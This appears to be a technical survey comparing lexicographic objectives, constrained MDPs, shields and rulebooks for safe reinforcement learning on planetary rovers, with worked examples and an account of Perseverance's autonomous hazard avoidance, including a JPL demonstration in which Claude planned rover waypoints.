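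These failures don't affect every task. If the second goal were to save time, the rover would have a reason to enter the charger. Vamplew and colleagues showed in 2011 that thresholded Q-learning can also fail when the first goal earns rewards along the way, because it can't account for the rewards the robot has already received. Skalse and colleagues' very small tolerances avoid the charger problem, but they would never let the rover take the detour.

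Tercan and Prabhu tried estimating Q-values from what the robot actually does next, instead of assuming it behaves perfectly. With this method, the policy kept oscillating. The robot deliberately chooses actions that are not the best for the first goal, which breaks a condition of the usual convergence proof.

### Changing direction to protect the first goal

Tercan and Prabhu's method instead adjusts the policy directly. It improves performance on the first goal until the value for the whole run reaches a threshold, then turns to the second. If the policy change that best improves the second goal would harm the first, the algorithm alters the direction of the change just enough to avoid that harm.

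Suppose the task and safety gradients point 120 degrees apart, so the best step for the task would reduce safety. Turning the step until it is 90 degrees from the safety gradient would leave safety unchanged only if the step were infinitely small. A longer step can still lower safety, much as walking straight ahead from the top of a round hill takes you downhill. The algorithm therefore projects the task gradient onto a cone containing all directions within 90° − Δ of the safety gradient, where the designer chooses Δ (delta). With Δ = 2°, the projected step is 88 degrees from the safety gradient and keeps about 85% of its original length.

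Tercan and Prabhu prove that this never reduces performance on a goal that has already met its threshold, if the steps are small enough and every goal is a concave function of the policy's parameters, shaped like a single smooth hill. The task return of a neural network rarely has this shape. An optional rule speeds up learning by ignoring any goal above its threshold, which lets the learner trade some of the surplus for progress on the next goal.

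In a maze where the first goal had rewards along the way, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. When the first goal was to reach the end and the second was to avoid bad ground, as in the charger example, 4 of 10 runs met that standard. The method isn't ready for a rover when more than half its training runs fail on the second task, but it improves on thresholded Q-learning, which can't solve these tasks at all.

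The third test was to find one particular fruit at the end of a branching tree, with six nutrients as ranked goals. The projection method found the fruit with a suitable Δ, while thresholded Q-learning and projection with Δ = 0 failed. The results were sensitive to Δ and averaged over only three runs. Tercan and Prabhu think a steadier learning algorithm would reduce this sensitivity.

### Continuous movements

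The action filter checks every action in a list, but a robot arm that can turn each joint by any amount has infinitely many actions. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) adapts the filter to such cases. The actions within a goal's tolerance form its "action indifference space". The combined Q-value equals the task Q-value inside this space and minus infinity outside it.

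A lexicographic objective applies an infinite penalty only to actions outside the safety tolerance, not to every risk. With two goals, the safest action is always within the tolerance, so the robot always has at least one action with a finite value.

The robot learns the goals in order of priority. While it learns the first, it gets a bonus for varying its actions. This helps it find many actions that are nearly equally good, so it has more to choose from when it learns the next goal. When it learns the second goal, the first policy proposes actions and the program rejects any outside the indifference space.

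Engineers can also train a robot on each goal separately and combine the results without further training. Rietz and colleagues did this with a simulated robot that had to reach an area at the top of a map without touching an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. The combined policy never hit the obstacle, but the robot sometimes got stuck inside the U because the navigation Q-values were based on driving straight through it. After further training on recorded data alone, the robot learned to drive out and around. In a second simulation, a robot arm with a nine-dimensional action space learned to reach a target while keeping out of a forbidden area.

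During this second stage of learning, the navigation robot had no collisions. But the filter offers no protection during the first stage, when the robot has to learn what a collision is. Its later safety depends on how accurate the first set of Q-values is. Designers also have to set the tolerances by hand, in units of Q-value, which Rietz and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult. They suggest looking at the Q-values in a few important states and choosing a tolerance that excludes the unwanted actions.

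Rietz and colleagues say their result turns a lexicographic problem into one with a single reward. This doesn't settle the dispute over single rewards, because their reward depends on the learned Q-values of the higher-priority goals, so a designer could not write it down before training.

### Goals that do not form a single list

A mission team may want to put survival first, then battery charge and wheel wear without ranking one above the other, and then science. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2022) represents such preferences as a graph, with an arrow from each goal to the goals below it. Each arrow has its own slack, which sets how much of the upper goal the robot may give up for the lower one. The arrows can't form a loop, and one goal at the bottom is optimised last.

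If the arrows form a single chain, the problem is an ordinary lexicographic one. If several goals all point directly to one goal at the bottom, the problem is a constrained MDP, with each limit measured from the best value of the corresponding upper goal.

The method keeps the total loss within a slack of δ by letting each action give up at most (1 − γ) × δ, which matches Skalse and colleagues' bound.

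The learner subtracts a penalty only when an action exceeds the slack, so safe actions keep their original values. Wray and colleagues calculate how large the multiplier on that penalty must be. If a forbidden action is worth 100 for the task, the best permitted one is worth 70, and the forbidden action exceeds the slack by 0.02, the multiplier must be at least (100 − 70) / 0.02 = 1,500. If the forbidden action exceeds the slack by only 0.0001, the multiplier must be at least 300,000. Wray and colleagues added the method to PPO and demonstrated it on a navigation task, in simulation and on a real robot.

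### Ranking temporal-logic rules above reward

The first goal can also be a rule in temporal logic, such as visiting a charger at least once every 90 steps. The learner first maximises the probability of satisfying the rule, then uses the reward to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum.

This order would fix a limitation in Rommel and colleagues' satellite planning, which had no way to find a safer plan if the most rewarding one failed the safety check. A lexicographic planner would first find the highest achievable probability of obeying the altitude and manoeuvre rules. It would then pick the plan that returns the best data from those within a chosen slack of that probability, of which there is always at least one.

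Some rules have no deadline, such as one requiring a robot to keep returning to its charger forever. Tercan and Prabhu mention 2021 work by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, who used formal methods to turn a ranked list of such rules into an MDP with a single objective.

All these rules count a near miss as a complete failure. A rover that reaches its charger one step late breaks the rule just as much as one that never reaches it, so when no policy can obey the rule, it gives the learner no incentive to arrive slightly late rather than never.

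### Rulebooks with separate risk limits

A rulebook instead measures how badly each rule is broken. In a risk-aware rulebook, designers also choose a risk measure and an acceptable limit for each rule. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, ranks policies by their excess risk on each rule:

excess risk = risk − limit, or 0 if the risk is within the limit.

For a rover, the first rule might limit the probability of loss to 2%, and the second might limit the average delay in the worst 5% of runs to 10 days. Routes with loss probabilities of 1% and 2% tie on the first rule because both meet the limit, so the choice between them depends on the second. In the earlier delay example, the route that always takes a day has no excess, while the route with a 1% chance of a 100-day delay has a CVaR of 20 days and an excess of 10.

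If science is the last goal, a rulebook with a 2% limit on loss selects Edge among the four ways to the outcrop. In the winter version, every option is three percentage points riskier, so none meets the limit. The rulebook strictly minimizes risk only when no option meets the limit, so here it selects Stay, which exceeds the limit by one percentage point. In the same situation, a slack of one percentage point selected Detour.

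Rules may also share a rank or have no order between them. Wongpiromsarn's algorithm first extends such a rulebook to a single ordered list. A policy that is best under that list is also best under the original rulebook, although extending the rulebook differently might lead to another policy.

The algorithm needs no formula for the risks. It can be enough to run a simulation that returns the risk of a given policy, as long as the designers know how fast that risk can change when the policy changes. Suppose the policy has one setting, the distance the rover keeps from the sand, between 0 and 8 metres, and its loss probability changes by at most one percentage point per metre. The algorithm divides the range in two and tests the middle of each half:

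| Distance kept | Risk in the middle | Possible risk in this half | Possible excess over 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 m | 6% | 4% to 8% | 2 to 6 points |
| 4 to 8 m | 2.5% | 0.5% to 4.5% | 0 to 2.5 points |

A distance of 6 metres has an excess of 0.5 points, which is better than anything in the first half. The algorithm discards that half, divides the other again and continues. If time runs out, it can return the 6-metre policy with a guarantee that its excess is within 0.5 points of the best possible. The next rule then chooses among all policies that might be within this gap, so the gap works like slack, but its size depends on the available computing time.

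The guarantee assumes the simulation gives the exact risk, but engineers usually estimate CVaR from a limited number of runs. Like the safety proofs for exploring unknown ground, it also requires a correct maximum rate of change. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of policy settings, so the method suits a controller with a few settings better than a large neural network. Wongpiromsarn tested the method on an artificial problem with a known answer and on a simulated car merging onto a highway, with rules for collisions, hard braking by cars behind, following distance and comfort.

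### Learning the order from recorded data

Trying out dangerous actions is unacceptable on many real machines, so Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. The policy has to stay close to the one that produced the recordings, because the data say little about actions that nobody tried. Training has two phases:

1. Minimise the expected cost.
2. Starting from the resulting policy, raise the reward while keeping the expected cost within a preset budget.

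In both phases the learner imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones. In the first phase, the weight is exp(−β × extra cost), where the extra cost is the action's expected cost minus the average for its state. With β = 2, an action whose cost is 0.5 below average has a weight of 2.7 and one 0.5 above has a weight of 0.37, so the learner imitates the first about seven times as strongly. In the second phase, the weight grows with the expected extra reward and shrinks with the extra cost times a Lagrange multiplier. The cost term keeps the policy from losing the safe behavior it learned in the first phase.

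Yang and colleagues call this a strict priority, but the budget in the second phase makes it less than strict. If the recordings covered all four ways to the outcrop and the budget were 5%, the first phase would lead to Stay. The second phase could then use the whole budget, and its best policy would be the constrained MDP's mixture of Edge and Direct. The first phase gives training a safe starting policy without changing which policy is best at the end.

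The multiplier also needs an estimate of the current policy's cost. Yang and colleagues suggest calculating this estimate from a random batch of the recordings. Those recordings came from the old policy, so their average cost can be misleading if the current policy behaves differently.

A second version ranks several safety costs and puts reward last. Each cost has its own budget and its own phase, and each phase searches only among policies that meet the earlier budgets. For a car, the order could be collisions, traffic violations and then reward. For a rover, it might be permanent loss of the vehicle, wheel damage and then science.

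Yang and colleagues also estimate how much data the method needs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows with

T⁴ / ε²,

where T is 1/(1 − γ) and ε is the permitted error. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 takes 10,000 times as much. The requirement also grows with the size of the neural network, with the number of ranked costs, and with how often the new policy visits situations that are rare in the recordings. If the recordings contain no driving on sand at all, the theorem can't say anything about a policy that drives there.

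The theorem bounds the cost of the policy after the first phase and the reward lost by the final policy, but not the cost of the final policy, which is the one the robot would use.

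## How do lexicographic objectives compare with constraints and shields?

With the right settings, lexicographic objectives, constrained MDPs and shields all lead to the same policy. They differ in who has to supply which number, and in what happens when the terrain is worse than the designers expected.

### When the methods agree

If engineers know the lowest loss probability that any policy can achieve, they can solve a lexicographic problem as a constrained MDP with that probability as its budget. Only the safest policies meet this budget, and the solution is the one with the highest task return, as it is in the lexicographic problem. In the rover example the budget is 0%, and both methods select Stay.

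*Beyond Scalar Rewards* illustrates the link between constrained and lexicographic methods with an agent that has to reach a target behind an unsafe region. The agent's risk is the share of its path inside the region. With a risk limit of zero, both methods send the agent around the region. With a looser limit, or with the penalty in the example, the agent takes a shorter path that cuts through part of it.

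Yang and colleagues say that solving a constrained MDP is equivalent to solving a series of lexicographic ones. This can't be true in general if safety ranks strictly above science. Under a 5% risk budget, the rover's best policy mixes Edge and Direct, whereas a strict ranking selects Stay. To turn a budget into a ranking, designers have to change the top goal from "as little risk as possible" to "no more than 5%", so that all risks up to 5% tie. Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks work this way.

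A shield can also produce the lexicographic policy if it allows only the actions that keep risk at its minimum. Let ρ(s) be the lowest possible probability of losing the rover from state s, with ρ = 100% if the rover is already lost. As with other probabilistic shields, the risk of an action is the expected value of ρ in the next state. This shield allows an action in state s only if its risk equals ρ(s). Every state has at least one allowed action, because ρ(s) is the smallest risk among the actions available there.

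As long as the rover takes only allowed actions, the average of ρ over the possible next states equals the present ρ. After any number of steps n, therefore,

ρ(start) = average of ρ over the states the rover may be in after n steps.

A lost rover counts as 100% in that average and no state counts as less than zero, so the probability that the rover is lost by step n is at most ρ(start). This holds for every n, so it holds for the whole drive. The risk can't be lower than ρ(start), because that is the minimum. All policies that the shield allows are therefore equally safe, and no other policy is safer.

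If a policy has some chance of taking a blocked action, the average of ρ rises at that step. It can't fall again, because no action has a risk below ρ(s), so the total risk is above the minimum. The shield therefore leaves only the safest policies. A learner that maximises the task return among them finds the lexicographic solution.

In the small grid with the gravel, this shield also makes the rover go around the gravel if it starts in A3. But if the rover starts on the gravel in B3, it may slip whatever it does. North, east and west all have a 4% risk, so the shield allows all three, and the rover goes east, straight to the outcrop, because that move has the highest task return.

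The proof works because safety here means staying out of a state, and it fails when the rover has to reach one. In the earlier maze, a rover that pushes against the edge of the grid can still reach the charger with certainty afterwards, so a filter on the chance of arriving lets it push forever without ever getting there. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) studies games against an opponent in which the player has a ranked list of states to reach and states to avoid. It proves that optimal deterministic strategies exist, but the player may have to remember which goals it has already met or violated. The lower-ranked goals are also of these two kinds, rather than a sum of rewards.

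### The rover example on ordinary and failing ground

Now suppose the ground under the parked rover is slowly giving way. The loss probabilities become 6% for Stay, 4% for Detour, 5% for Edge and 13% for Direct, while the task returns remain 0, 40, 70 and 100. The table shows each method's choice, with its loss probability and task return in brackets. The shields treat each option as a single action.

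| Method | Ordinary ground | Failing ground |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, weight 10 | Edge (2%, 70) | Edge (5%, 70) |
| Penalty, weight 50 | Stay (0%, 0) | Detour (4%, 40) |
| Constrained MDP, budget 5% | Edge 5/8, Direct 3/8 (5%, 81.25) | Edge (5%, 70) |
| Constrained MDP, budget 2% | Edge (2%, 70) | No solution |
| Shield, 5% limit per action | Edge (2%, 70) | Edge (5%, 70) |
| Shield, safest actions only | Stay (0%, 0) | Detour (4%, 40) |
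| Strict lexicographic order | Stay (0%, 0) | Detour (4%, 40) |
| Lexicographic order, slack of 1 point | Detour (1%, 40) | Edge (5%, 70) |
| Rulebook, 2% limit | Edge (2%, 70) | Detour (4%, 40) |

If a team sets a 2% risk budget before the drive, the constrained problem has no solution on failing ground, where even the safest option has a 4% risk. A lexicographic objective needs no budget and selects Detour. No preset budget suits every site, because one high enough to allow a solution at the riskiest site permits needless risk at all the others, and a lower one leaves the riskiest site without a solution.

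A learner with a Lagrange multiplier may still reach a sensible policy when no policy can meet its risk budget, but the multiplier then keeps growing until small errors in estimated risk can outweigh differences in scientific return. With the earlier update rule, a 2% budget, a step size of 0.1 and a multiplier that starts at 4, the learner first picks Edge. Edge exceeds the budget by three points, so the multiplier rises by 0.3 per round. After 87 rounds it passes 30, and the learner switches to Detour, which the strict order also picks. Detour exceeds the budget too, so the multiplier keeps rising, now by 0.2 per round. After another 5,000 rounds it is about 1,030, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in the estimated risk shifts the score by 103 points, more than the whole range of returns.

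Planners with a reliable model can avoid this by first calculating the lowest achievable risk, here 4%, and then setting the budget at or slightly above it. That amounts to solving the lexicographic problem with a little slack. The slack also helps a multiplier method converge, because its usual guarantee requires at least one policy strictly inside the limit. Skalse and colleagues add their tolerance to the safety limit for this reason.

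### Too high a price for a little safety

The main objection to a strict order is that a robot following it will give up any amount of task return for a negligible gain in safety. On ordinary ground, the rover would never move. If the failing ground had one more route, with a loss probability of 4.0001% and a return of 1,000, the rover would still take Detour. It would give up 960 points of science to reduce its probability of loss by 0.0001 percentage points.

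The lexicographic order doesn't cause this problem when the best options tie on safety. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives a four-step example in which leaving certain states carries a 10% chance of disaster. The agent turns away from a high reward when it starts in a state where the other direction is safer, but goes for the reward when it starts in a state where both directions are equally safe.

Routes often tie on the top goal when a robot can meet that goal completely. *A Lexicographic Search Method for Multi-Objective Motion Planning* (Shan and Englot, 2019) ranks goals such as staying out of an observer's sight or keeping a communications link. Many paths have a cost of exactly zero on such goals, so the planner chooses between them using the lower-ranked goals, and finally distance, time or energy. The designer doesn't have to weigh metres of driving against seconds in view. Minimising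 the probability of losing the robot on sand is a less suitable top goal, because that probability is rarely zero and almost never equal for two routes.

Slack is the usual remedy. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, combine slack with conditional preferences, so the order of the goals can depend on the situation. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use a ranking with slack to limit side effects that a robot's model leaves out. The robot learns a penalty for them from feedback, and the method reduced side effects in three test domains.

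However, slack only shifts the problem to a different threshold. With a slack of one percentage point, the rover on ordinary ground accepts a 1% risk for 40 points of science, but it would accept the same risk for a hundredth of a point. It ignores differences in safety within the slack and still rejects any further risk, however much science it would gain. A designer who objects to both behaviors has an exchange rate between risk and science in mind, which a penalty would express better.

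Thresholds have the same weakness. If every risk up to 2% counts as equally good, the rover takes Edge on ordinary ground, and would do so even if Edge returned only slightly more than Detour. But with a threshold, unlike with slack, the designer knows the permitted risk in advance. On failing ground every option's risk exceeds 2%, so the rover takes Detour, the least risky option.

Another reply is that inaction looks safe only because the designers didn't count it as failure. A mission that parks its rover for good has failed, even if the rover is intact. If the top goal is to avoid mission failure, and every rover that sets out and survives reaches the outcrop, the failure probabilities on ordinary ground are 100% for Stay, 1% for Detour, 2% for Edge and 10% for Direct. The strict order then selects Detour. The 2012 theory of goal-oriented MDPs with dead ends also gives top priority to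 the probability of reaching the goal.

This gets the rover moving, but it counts a parked rover as no better than a lost one. If the only route had a 99% risk of loss, the rover would take it, because parking counts as certain failure. Designers could instead define failure over the whole mission, so that a rover with other targets ahead can skip one dangerous outcrop. They would then have to predict how likely the rover is to succeed at those later targets. Under either definition, the rover still rejects Edge over a single percentage point.

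### Fixed instructions for every starting point

Lexicographic objectives can allow simpler optimal policies than constraints do. The best policy for a constrained MDP may have to choose actions at random, and which policy is best can depend on where the robot starts. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (NeurIPS 2025) proves that every finite lexicographic MDP whose discounting meets a certain condition has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

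The proof removes options goal by goal:

1. Find the best achievable value of the top goal for every action in every state.
2. Delete every action that falls short of the best one in its state. All policies that remain are equally good on the top goal.
3. Treat what is left as an ordinary MDP with the next goal as its reward, and repeat.

An ordinary discounted MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every state, so the smaller MDP left at the end of this process has one too.

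A strict lexicographic order would be convenient for a mission team because the right choice at the sand wouldn't depend on how many drives start elsewhere. A rover that replans halfway also wouldn't need to know how much risk it has already run. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* attributes this difference to the Independence axiom, which lexicographic problems satisfy but constrained ones violate.

In the paper's text of May 2025, however, the theorem has a condition that excludes the paper's own main example. It requires every goal's discount factor to be below 1. For a single disaster that outweighs everything else, the same paper derives a utility with these two parts:

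safety part now = 1 × safety part later

task part now = reward × probability of safety later + γ × task part later

The discount factor for safety is exactly 1, because the probability of surviving the drive is the same whether a disaster comes early or late. So the theorem as printed doesn't cover the safety objective.

The result still holds for this utility if γ is below 1 for the task. The earlier proof about the shield, which uses no discounting, shows that all policies restricted to the safest actions are equally safe. The probability of safety after each action is therefore a fixed number, and the rest of the problem is an ordinary discounted MDP. For drives of a fixed length, γ can also be 1, but the state must then include the number of steps remaining, because the best action may depend on it.

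Discounting safety just to satisfy the theorem would be a mistake. Suppose one route has a 1% risk of loss at step 1 and another has a 2% risk at step 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, the risks count as 0.99% and 0.73%. The route with twice the risk ranks as safer, and under a strict order no amount of scientific return can reverse that ranking.

Slack also weakens the result. If the rover on ordinary ground is allowed five percentage points of slack over the whole drive, its best policy is again the random mixture of Edge and Direct, and the best choice at the sand depends on how often drives begin there. Setting a separate tolerance for each action keeps the instructions fixed, but the losses can add up over a long drive. Lexicographic objectives therefore have the clearest advantage over a constrained MDP when the order is strict, but missions have the least reason to adopt a strict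 order.

### Experiments against constrained learners

Skalse and colleagues tested three lexicographic learners against three constrained ones in simulation, training each one ten times. The lexicographic learners were LDQN, which filters actions by their Q-values, and LA2C and LPPO, which adjust a policy directly. Among the constrained learners, RCPO had to keep the average cost within a limit, AproPO had to keep both cost and reward within permitted ranges, and VaR_AC had to keep the cost under a set figure with a probability of at least 95%.

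In CartSafe, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost when it leaves a safe region. The cost limit for the constrained learners was 10. All the learners except VaR_AC became quite safe. Of these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as learners that ignored the cost. RCPO and AproPO came next. LA2C and LPPO earned the least because they reduced the cost more aggressively.

GridNav is a large grid with a goal and unsafe squares, where the robot has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction at each step. The limit was 5. LDQN was the safest learner but earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC.

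LDQN's result may be an example of the inaction problem. If the grid has a corner where random moves can't carry the robot onto an unsafe square, a robot following a strict ranking should stay there. In that case, LDQN learned the optimal policy for that ranking, and the other two lexicographic learners earned their reward by failing to learn it. LDQN's tolerance was also 5% of the highest safety Q-value, so it would have been almost zero wherever the robot could be nearly perfectly safe. Poor learning could also explain the result, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

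In Intersection, a car has to cross a junction in dense traffic. It earns 10 points for arriving and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. No method was much safer than acting at random, although the learners still increased their reward. LA2C and RCPO earned the most reward of the methods that took cost into account.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that lexicographic learners fail gracefully, because they pursue the second goal when the first is too difficult. For a rover this would be dangerous, because a learner that can't tell safe routes from unsafe ones will treat them as tied and choose by scientific value alone. An engineer would probably prefer a rover that stopped and asked for help.

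These comparisons don't show which approach is better at the same task. A constrained learner with a cost limit of 10 isn't trained to reduce its cost to 2, so a lexicographic learner's lower cost reflects a different goal as much as a better algorithm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the methods produce slightly different kinds of policy. A closer test would set each constrained learner's limit to the cost the lexicographic learner reached, then compare their rewards.

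LDQN's performance in CartSafe changed only gradually as the tolerance varied from 0 to 1, so the tolerance did not need to be chosen precisely.

### LexiSafe on recorded data

Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe on 12 simulated tasks from DSRL, a public benchmark of recorded runs for offline safe learning. Five tasks set a speed limit, and in the other seven, balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run or circle. The team trained LexiSafe five times per task and evaluated the trained policies on 250 runs. A normalised cost below 1 means the average cost is within the budget.

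The averages in the table come from the individual task results, because the published average costs for one method, BC-Safe, don't match its results on those tasks.

| Method | Tasks within budget | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe (imitates only safe recordings) | 9 of 12 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| COptiDICE | 4 of 12 | 0.52 | 2.45 |
| CPQ | 7 of 12 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| FISOR (hard limits) | 12 of 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
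| LSPC-O (separate models for safety and reward) | 12 of 12 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| LexiSafe | 12 of 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

LexiSafe earned the highest average reward of the three methods that met every budget. Its lead over LSPC-O was small in most tasks, and LSPC-O did better in two. LexiSafe's lead was largest on the task with a circling ball, where it earned 0.71 to LSPC-O's 0.47, and the one with a running four-legged robot, where it earned 0.65 to LSPC-O's 0.44.

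LexiSafe also had the highest cost of those three methods, almost three times that of LSPC-O and nine times that of FISOR. A strict order with safety first would rank it last. Yang and colleagues argue that the exact cost is irrelevant as long as it stays below 1. Constrained MDPs treat cost this way, and LexiSafe is partly a constrained method because its second phase keeps a cost budget and a Lagrange multiplier. Its scores are evidence that training for safety first gives a constrained learner a good start.

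On the swimming task LexiSafe's average cost was 0.92, so many individual runs may have exceeded the budget.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues tested the version with several ranked costs in a driving simulator. They ranked crashes above speeding in some runs and speeding above crashes in others. In both cases, the learner brought the first cost within its limit, then the second, and then raised the reward while staying within both limits. Because it could satisfy both limits under either order, the experiment provides little evidence about what the ranking does when safety goals conflict.

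In the same study, a learner trained on a single weighted reward, with a weight of 1 on speeding and 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 on crashes, didn't produce a satisfactory policy at any of these settings. That counts against fixed penalties, at least with this learning method and these recordings. A learner with a limit on each cost but no ranking would have been a better test of whether the ranking itself helps.

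### No direct test against shields or on planetary ground

No published experiment seems to compare a lexicographic learner directly with a shield. Researchers mostly test shields against other shields, constrained learners or learners with no protection. For example, Pranger and Könighofer trained robots on a slippery cliff above lava, using shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Robots with either shield earned high reward early in training with few violations, whereas the unshielded robot learned the task reasonably well but kept falling into the lava.

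Given the true risks, a shield that allows only the safest actions and a strict lexicographic order lead to the same final policy, so a comparison would be interesting mainly for what happens during training. A shield with a correct model can block a bad action the first time the learner proposes it, while a lexicographic learner has to discover the danger from experience. If the model is wrong, the shield may permanently block the best route or allow a dangerous one. A lexicographic learner would at least get evidence of the mistake, though it might lose a rover in the process.

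Newer shields are closer to lexicographic objectives because they also learn the risks. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a list of permitted actions for each state, which the program revises as the robot gathers data. A Q-learner then takes the best permitted action, which is nearly what a lexicographic Q-learner does. The robot sometimes has to try actions outside the list to improve the shield, so this method also has to trade safety against exploration.

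*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that does not need a complete model of the environment. The shield learns to estimate the probability that an option, a sequence of actions the robot treats as one choice, will finish safely. This estimate has much the same role as a lexicographic learner's safety Q-value. In simulated navigation tasks, training with this shield was considerably safer than with one that judges single steps, and the robot did the task equally well. The comparison also included other safe learning methods, but the summary of the results lists no lexicographic one.

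Lexicographic learning also appears to be untested on planetary terrain. The closest work is probably Shan and Englot's path search, tested on a real ground robot with a laser scanner. Their robot planned on a known network of paths and did not have to learn what was dangerous.

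## How do rovers and spacecraft avoid hazards today, and where is learning used?

Perseverance avoids hazards using rules that engineers wrote, not a learned policy. Before each drive, planners on Earth decide how much autonomy to give the rover. On an unguarded drive, it follows the path they sent without acting on what its terrain software detects. On a guarded drive, it follows their path but checks the ground ahead and stops if an obstacle is in the way. With AutoNav, its self-driving system, it steers around the obstacle. *AI for Science* (Mercer, 2026), a set of NASA slides, describes a guarded drive in June 2021 that stopped in front of a rock and a drive in April 2023 on which AutoNav went around the hazards.

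Maimone and colleagues give the distances Perseverance had driven in each mode by 11 December 2025:

| Mode | Distance | Share of all driving | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 9.9 km | 23.4% | 82 m per hour |
| Guarded | 0.3 km | 0.6% | 91 m per hour |
| AutoNav | 31.9 km | 75.3% | 93 m per hour |

The same paper says that over 90% of the driving was autonomous. Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) also gives about 90%, up to October 2024, compared with 6.2% for the older Curiosity rover. The 90% figure may include drives on which the rover mapped the terrain but followed a path planned by a human, so three quarters is the safer estimate of the share of the distance AutoNav itself steered.

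AutoNav was slightly faster on average than unguarded driving, but planners choose the mode to suit the ground, so the comparison isn't fair. On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, the longest distance any Mars rover had covered in a day, and AutoNav steered for 403 of them.

### How AutoNav picks a path

AutoNav's path planner is called Enhanced Autonomous Navigation, or ENav. Toupet, Ono and colleagues described it in a 2025 paper, *Enhanced Autonomous Navigation on the Perseverance Mars Rover*. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025), which summarises the paper, ENav looks up to 15 metres ahead and checks each wheel separately against the height of the ground. It also compares different routes and applies the "keep-in" and "keep-out" areas that human operators mark on the map.

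Earlier rovers could avoid some obstacles, but not if several were close together. Perseverance crossed Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide, in about a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*.

*MLNav* (2022) describes how ENav chooses from a tree of candidate paths:

1. Calculate what it would cost to reach the goal by each path.
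2. Sort the paths by this cost, cheapest first.
3. Starting at the top of the list, check each path for collisions.
4. Stop when at least one path has passed and the number of checks has reached a preset figure.

The collision checks take up most of the computing time, which is why ENav doesn't check every path. Suppose the preset number is three and the costs are as follows (the numbers are invented):

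| Path | Goal cost | Collision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Blocked | None |
| B | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| C | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| D | 13 | 0 | 13 |

ENav checks paths A, B and C, then takes C without checking D, which is better. If A, B and C were all blocked, it would check D too, because it needs at least one path that passes. Running out of checks can therefore make the rover miss a better route, but it doesn't put the rover on an unchecked one.

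The collision check seems to act as both a hard limit and a graded cost. *MLNav* notes that the best path may lie below the cut-off even when several paths are feasible. This could not happen if the check only passed or failed paths, because the first path to pass would always be the cheapest.

*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu and Ghosh, 2018) presents a hazard check designed for slow spacecraft computers, an algorithm called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE). Working out exactly how a six-wheeled rover will settle on rough ground takes many rounds of calculation. ACE instead calculates limits on how far the body could tilt, how far the suspension could bend and how close the underside could come to the ground.

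Suppose a rock is 30 centimetres high and ACE calculates that the rover's underside will be between 28 and 36 centimetres above the ground there. ACE rejects the path, although the rover would probably clear the rock. Otsu and Ghosh guarantee that the limits are conservative, but the guarantee covers only geometry and doesn't account for soft sand.

### Limits that engineers can move

To handle sand, the rover relies on keep-out areas and on measuring its own slip. It uses visual odometry, which compares successive images to work out how far it actually moved, and stops driving if the slip exceeds a set limit.

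ACE checks a path before the rover takes it, whereas the slip limit acts only once the wheels are slipping. The slip limit works if the rover can still get out at that point.

The slip limit is a hard constraint for the rover, but the team can change it. On Summerland Trail, planners raised it above 50% so that AutoNav could keep driving, but many drives still stopped early. In late 2024 the rover reached ground so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, which halted two drives. For the next drive, planners turned off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. According to the mechanical specifications, the rover could still free itself after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress, and the ground there had proved firm. The planners accepted more risk to make progress, much as a designer does by adding slack to a lexicographic objective, but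 they decided case by case and did not assign a probability to the risk.

A keep-out area also works only if the rover's position estimate is accurate. In February 2026 Perseverance matched its camera images to an orbital map to correct that estimate. The calculation runs on the fast processor with the unreliable memory, so the rover repeats it and accepts the answer only if two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. On 2 February the first attempt failed and the next two agreed. Maimone and colleagues say this was the first time a NASA Mars rover had used a processor without radiation hardening in an onboard safety assessment.

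### Two drives planned by a vision-language model

Human planners normally choose the waypoints that AutoNav steers between. For the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, chose them instead. JPL ran the demonstration with the AI company Anthropic, using its Claude models.

The model used the same kind of information as the planners, including orbital images and slope data. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. They did this mainly to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. Such a test can't reveal a weak crust that nobody has measured.

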